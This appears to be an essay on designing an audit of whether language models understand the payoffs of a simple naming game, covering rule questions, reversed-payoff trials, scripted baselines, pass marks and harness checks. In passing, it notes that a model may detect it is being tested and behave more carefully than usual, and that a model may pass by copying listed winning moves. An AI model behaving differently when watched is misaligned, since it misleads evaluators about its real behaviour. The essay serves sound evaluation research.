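*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent based on GPT-5.6 wrote manuals for the public games, and that the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% with their help. If the manuals explained the rules, this score is good evidence that GPT-5.6 understood them well enough to teach them, but Gemini may only have copied winning moves listed in the manuals. Testing Gemini on a new level with the same rules, and no moves to copy, would help show which happened.

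## What an audit would have to include

The naming game with two letters is simple enough that an experimenter could give one model nearly every kind of test that researchers have so far tried separately. No published study seems to have done this.

### Deciding what to claim

"Llama 3.1 understands the naming game" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that Llama 3.1 70B, with a particular prompt and harness and up to 20 rounds of history, chooses its letter according to the payoffs when these are between −50 and 900 points. Changing any of these details could change the result. The experimenter should write the claim down before testing, because afterwards it will be tempting to narrow it to whatever the model passed.

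Psychologists would call the next problem one of validity. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) credits Cronbach and Meehl with formalizing *construct validity*, whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also uses *content validity*, whether a test covers every relevant part of that property, and *external validity*, whether the result holds in other settings. As a test of understanding, an ordinary score in the naming game has poor construct validity, because a model can score as well by copying as by calculating. Questions about the rules alone have poor content validity, because they don't test whether the model can keep track of the game and act on it. Chalamalasetti and colleagues accepted a game as a valid test only if someone could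 explain how it challenges the ability being tested.

The experimenter also has to check the software. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their own study of 1,855 games between seven models. They had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and some models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The software then recorded a fixed move without warning. In a bluffing game, it supplied 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 moves. It recorded an empty reply as a defection in the prisoner's dilemma and as the equilibrium bid in an auction, so a model that had returned nothing in the auction appeared to bid perfectly.

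An audit should compare every recorded move with the raw reply, and count a move as wrong if the reply doesn't contain it. It should also check that the prompt matches the code. In one study, a prompt told both players that they would earn a point for a good prediction, but the software awarded points to only one of them.

### Questions about the rules and the history

The audit begins with questions about the rules, such as "What does Player 1 get if both players choose F?", to check that the model has read the payoff table correctly. The experimenter asks 20 questions with the usual payoffs (100 points for a match and −50 for a mismatch) and 20 with those payoffs swapped, because a model that recognizes a coordination game can guess that a match earns more points without reading the numbers.

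With only two payoffs, a guesser will get about half of these questions right. Chalamalasetti and colleagues had the same problem with yes-or-no questions and used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the score expected by chance and rescales the rest. If a model is right 90% of the time and chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

The experimenter next asks the model questions about the history, to rule out the possibility that it has lost track of the game. The most useful question is which letter Player 2 has played more often, since the best move depends on it. The experimenter asks 20 such questions at each of four history lengths (5, 10, 20 and 40 rounds). If the claim is about a model without running totals, the prompt must leave them out. The rest of the audit uses histories no longer than the longest one the model handles.

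A reasonable pass mark for each set of questions is 19 out of 20. A model that answers 99% of such questions correctly would pass about 98% of the time, and one that answers 90% correctly would pass 39% of the time.

### Moves that depend on the history and the payoffs

The experimenter then asks for moves. In each trial the experimenter shows the model a new history, played under the usual payoffs, and tells it that Player 2 is a program that picks one of the letters in four rounds out of five, whatever Player 1 does. The model has to work out from the history which letter that is. Half of the histories favour F, and the other half are the same histories with the letters exchanged. No history ends with the program's less common letter, so copying its usual letter and copying its latest letter give the same move. The experimenter also states the payoffs for the next round in every prompt,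 even when they haven't changed, so that the presence of an announcement is not a clue.

There are three sets of 20 trials:

- **Usual payoffs.** The partner's usual letter is correct. A model with a favourite letter will be right only ten times, so this set shows whether moves vary with the state.
- **Reversed payoffs.** The other letter is correct. This set catches a copier.
- **Unequal payoffs.** A mismatch loses 50 points again and a match on the usual letter earns 100, but a match on the other letter earns 300 in ten trials and 900 in the other ten. The usual letter averages 70 points. The other letter averages 20 points with the smaller prize and 140 with the larger one, so the model should switch only for the larger one.

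Moves that vary with the history of play are weak evidence on their own that a model understands the game. Flint Ashery and colleagues rightly point out that a committed minority of players who always used one name could convert a whole population of models, which would not happen if the models were following a fixed script. The models would also switch, however, if they were only copying other players.

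An audit would also have to check which part of the history affects the move. Ashery and colleagues measured the choices of Llama 3.1 70B before it had been trained to follow instructions. After one round, it preferred the same one of two names whatever had happened in that round, with a probability between 53% and 71%. The probability depended more on the name the model had played than on the one its partner had played. Only the partner's name helps to predict what the partner will do next, so the model was responding mainly to the wrong part of the history. An experimenter who looked only at the model's most likely choice would have seen no response to the history, which is a good reason to record probabilities where the model's provider makes them available.

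The experimenter repeats all three sets with random strings in place of the letters, listed in the opposite order, and again with the prompt rewritten as a list. These mechanism-preserving changes rule out play that depends on particular labels or layouts. The effect of rewording a prompt can vary widely between models. In the bluffing game studied by Pechon-Elkins and Chun, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed with low cards about 59% of the time under three descriptions of the game, but GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 8% to at least 65% when a plainer description replaced the original. Only the original contained the word "bluff", so the rewording may have changed more than the style.

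### Simple programs as a check on the test

An experimenter can find out whether the trials catch the rules they are meant to catch by running scripted players through the same software. These are the numbers of correct moves to expect:

| Scripted player | Usual payoffs | Reversed | Unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks F | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Copies the partner's usual letter | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Copies if matching earns points, avoids the letter if it loses them | 20 | 20 | 10 |
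| Picks the letter with the larger prize, or copies if they are equal | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Returns an empty reply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculates the averages, with 10% random errors | about 18 | about 18 | about 18 |

If the empty player scores above zero, the software is making moves for it.

Another useful script is a table of the model's own probabilities of choosing each name after each possible history. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaces each of four models with such a table, and simulations with the tables closely reproduce simulations with the models. With two names and a memory of five rounds, the table needs at most 1,365 entries. The entries contain no payoffs, so the table would play the reversed trials exactly as it plays the usual ones.

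An audit would have to compare the model with a simple script, which can make an impressive result look much less so. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, examined GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from 70 survey experiments. A prediction passed if it was reliably within 0.2 standard deviations of the effect on people. GPT-4 passed 58 comparisons, but a script that always predicted no effect passed 72, including 42 of GPT-4's 58. The evidence that GPT-4 responded to the experiments comes from the 16 comparisons that it passed and the script failed. A simulation that ignored the experiments, but was as noisy as GPT-4's predictions, would have passed only 1.58 such comparisons on average.

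### A new game with the same structure

A model might pass all the earlier trials with habits that work only for choosing between two names. The last part of the audit therefore uses an unfamiliar game in which the player must again predict a partner's habit and look up the best reply. For example, the prompt could describe three invented symbols in a ring and offer 100 points for choosing the symbol directly after the partner's. Copying the partner would then always be wrong, and avoiding the partner's symbol would still leave two to choose from.

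The ring changes from trial to trial, so a model that notices a resemblance to rock-paper-scissors still has to read the ring each time. This also partly answers Barrie and Törnberg, who asked for a completely new game.

### The pass mark

A model passes a set of 20 moves if at least 15 are correct. With two possible answers and independent trials, the chance of passing depends on how often the player is right:

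| Chance of a correct move | Chance of at least 15 out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% (chooses at random) | 2% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 75% | 62% |
| 90% (understands, but makes some errors) | 99% |

In the reversed set, a perfect copier gets all 20 wrong and fails. But a player that is right only three-quarters of the time usually passes, so a pass shows that the payoffs guide most of a model's moves but doesn't show that its error rate is low. Showing a low error rate requires a higher pass mark and more trials. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that no accuracy threshold establishes validity for every purpose, and that assessors should, where possible, set their standard before testing.

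An experimenter who picks the pass mark after the test can usually find one that the model passes. In the study by Shao and colleagues, the figure of 1.58 applies to a fixed margin of 0.2 for every comparison. If researchers could choose a different margin for each comparison after seeing the predictions, the simulation that ignored the experiments would beat the script on an expected 48.9 comparisons. Repeating a test until the model passes has a similar effect, since a random chooser has a better than even chance of passing at least one of 34 sets.

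Repeating some sets of moves is fair if the experimenter plans it. The audit has ten sets (three sets in three versions, plus the new game). A player who understands but errs 10% of the time has about an 11% chance of failing at least one. Allowing one repeat of each failed set, with new histories, cuts that chance to about 0.1%. It also raises a random chooser's chance of passing a given two-choice set from 2% to 4%.

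These figures all assume independent trials. A model at temperature 0 that is sent the same prompt 20 times will normally give the same answer each time, so a model that chose its answer by chance would pass half the time. With four different histories used five times each, it would pass 31% of the time, because it would need only three lucky answers out of four. Using 20 consecutive rounds of one game is no better, because a player that just switches letters after a loss could get all but the first reversed round right. For similar reasons, Ye and colleagues count a whole run of a simulation as one observation.

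Results from related models are also not fully independent. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that shared data or ancestry can make separate pieces of evidence depend on each other. If Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 both pass, they may have inherited the same habit, so the second pass adds less evidence than a pass by an unrelated model would.

### What each result permits

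The experimenter should not add the results into one score. The script that copies when matching pays and avoids when it doesn't gets 50 of the 60 moves right, or 83%, although it fails the unequal set completely as a test of calculation. The pattern of passes and failures shows much more:

| Result | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|
| Gives readable replies from the permitted list, but passes nothing else | Produces legal moves |
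| Also passes the rule questions | Can state the payoffs when asked |
| Passes the rule and history questions, but no set of moves | Can report the rules and history, but does not reliably use them |
| Passes with the usual payoffs, but not the reversed ones | Responds to the history, as a copier would |
| Passes with the usual and reversed payoffs, but not the unequal ones | Responds to whether matching pays |
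| Passes all three in the original version, but not when renamed or rewritten | Uses the payoffs with the original labels and layout |
| Passes all three in every version, but not the new game | Uses the payoffs in the naming game |
| Passes every set of moves, but not the questions | Acts on the payoffs, but cannot reliably report the rules or history |
| Passes everything | Uses the mechanism within the tested range |

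Even the last claim doesn't cover 200 rounds of history or a partner who adapts. A script could still pass every trial, for example by switching whenever a prize exceeds 550 points, the break-even value with this partner. For this reason, the tested range is part of the claim.

### What belongs to the player

Whether a model passes may depend on the harness, the software that runs it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that experiments designed for people assume a subject who persists over time. A person in round 20 remembers the earlier rounds, but the model in this audit has only the record of them that the harness sends. Kingston and colleagues therefore define their player as the model plus its prompts, the program that reads its answers, and the setup it runs on.

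If a simulation will supply running totals, notes or tools, the audit should supply them too, and researchers should state this in their claim. A researcher who wants to test the model alone should remove them. Both tests are reasonable, but passing with totals supplied doesn't show that the model can count.

Some tools do so much that the model's contribution becomes trivial. For example, if the harness printed the average points for each letter next to the question, a script that picks the larger number would pass every set of moves in the naming game. The model's pass would then be evidence about the tool that computed the averages. An experimenter can test for this by giving the same tools to a script that ignores the rules. If the script passes, the tools have done the part that the audit was supposed to measure. Notes that the model writes for itself are different, because the model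 has to decide what to record.

### Reasoning, questions and recognition

Researchers disagree about whether the model should write out its reasoning before it moves. Ashery and colleagues told their models to think step by step but to give the letter for their move first, and cut off each reply after six tokens. They wanted the prompt alone to determine the move, because written reasoning might amplify a model's biases and make their source harder to find. That is sensible in a study of bias, but in a test of ability it handicaps models that need to write down intermediate steps. The best solution is to run the audit with and without written reasoning and report both results.

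Questions asked before play can also teach the model what to look at. To avoid this, the experimenter asks each question in a separate conversation, much as Ashery and colleagues did when they replayed old histories. The experimenter could measure the effect by running extra trials, asking a rule question before the move in half of them, and comparing the two halves.

It is harder to decide what to do with models that fail a comprehension test. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) gave its models the test from the human version of a game in which players take turns to take or pass. Most scored above 97%. The study kept the weaker ones because their behaviour might still change in meaningful ways. Keeping them is defensible if the aim is to predict what a model will do, but much less so if the study attributes the behaviour to a social preference,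 because misreading the game can lead to the same behaviour.

A model may also recognize the experiment. In a test by Shao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognized a published experiment on social norms in all 20 attempts but never reproduced the published norm when asked. Recognizing a study and remembering its result therefore need separate tests. Flint Ashery and colleagues mention informal trials in which most models' responses attributed their choices in the ultimatum game to existing research. People can have this kind of knowledge too. Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students are more likely to reach equilibrium in coordination games.

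*Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) recommends recording when a model's training data ends. Data that ends before October 2024 can't include the naming-game paper, though it may include accounts of the earlier experiments with people. The date doesn't help if the model detects that it is being tested and processes the payoffs more carefully than usual. Mixing the audit's trials into ordinary runs, in the same format, would reduce that risk.

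### Cost and published standards

The audit takes about 320 calls to the model: 40 rule questions, 80 history questions and 200 moves. That is fewer than the 400 calls two models need to play each other in two games of 100 rounds. Pechon-Elkins and Chun paid about $80 for their 1,855 games and some extra tests, using mostly small, cheap models. Strong models that reason at length cost more, and the experimenter must repeat the audit for each model and each version of the prompt. But for most studies the main expense will probably be the time spent designing the trials and checking the software.

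Ye and colleagues answer the objection about cost by matching the checks to the claim and asking researchers to say what they left untested. With their Social Simulation Audit Card, researchers state the claim, choose which changes to test, register those changes and the criteria in advance, report how the results varied, and define the claim's scope. They then classify the result as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive.

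The most widely backed reporting standard is GUIDE-LLM, which Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published in July 2026 in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. More than 80 experts designed it, according to LMU Munich's *We introduce GUIDE-LLM* (2026). It is meant to make research transparent and reproducible, but a researcher could complete it for a model that had misread the game. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) comes closer to requiring an audit, because it calls for evidence that the model faithfully completed the task as the researchers used it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) provides a template for registering a study in advance and tells researchers to distinguish observed performance from inferred competence.

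Researchers should also publish the model's raw replies. Pechon-Elkins and Chun kept move records that did not show whether a model had chosen a move or the software had filled it in. They could correct their results only because they had also kept the transcripts.
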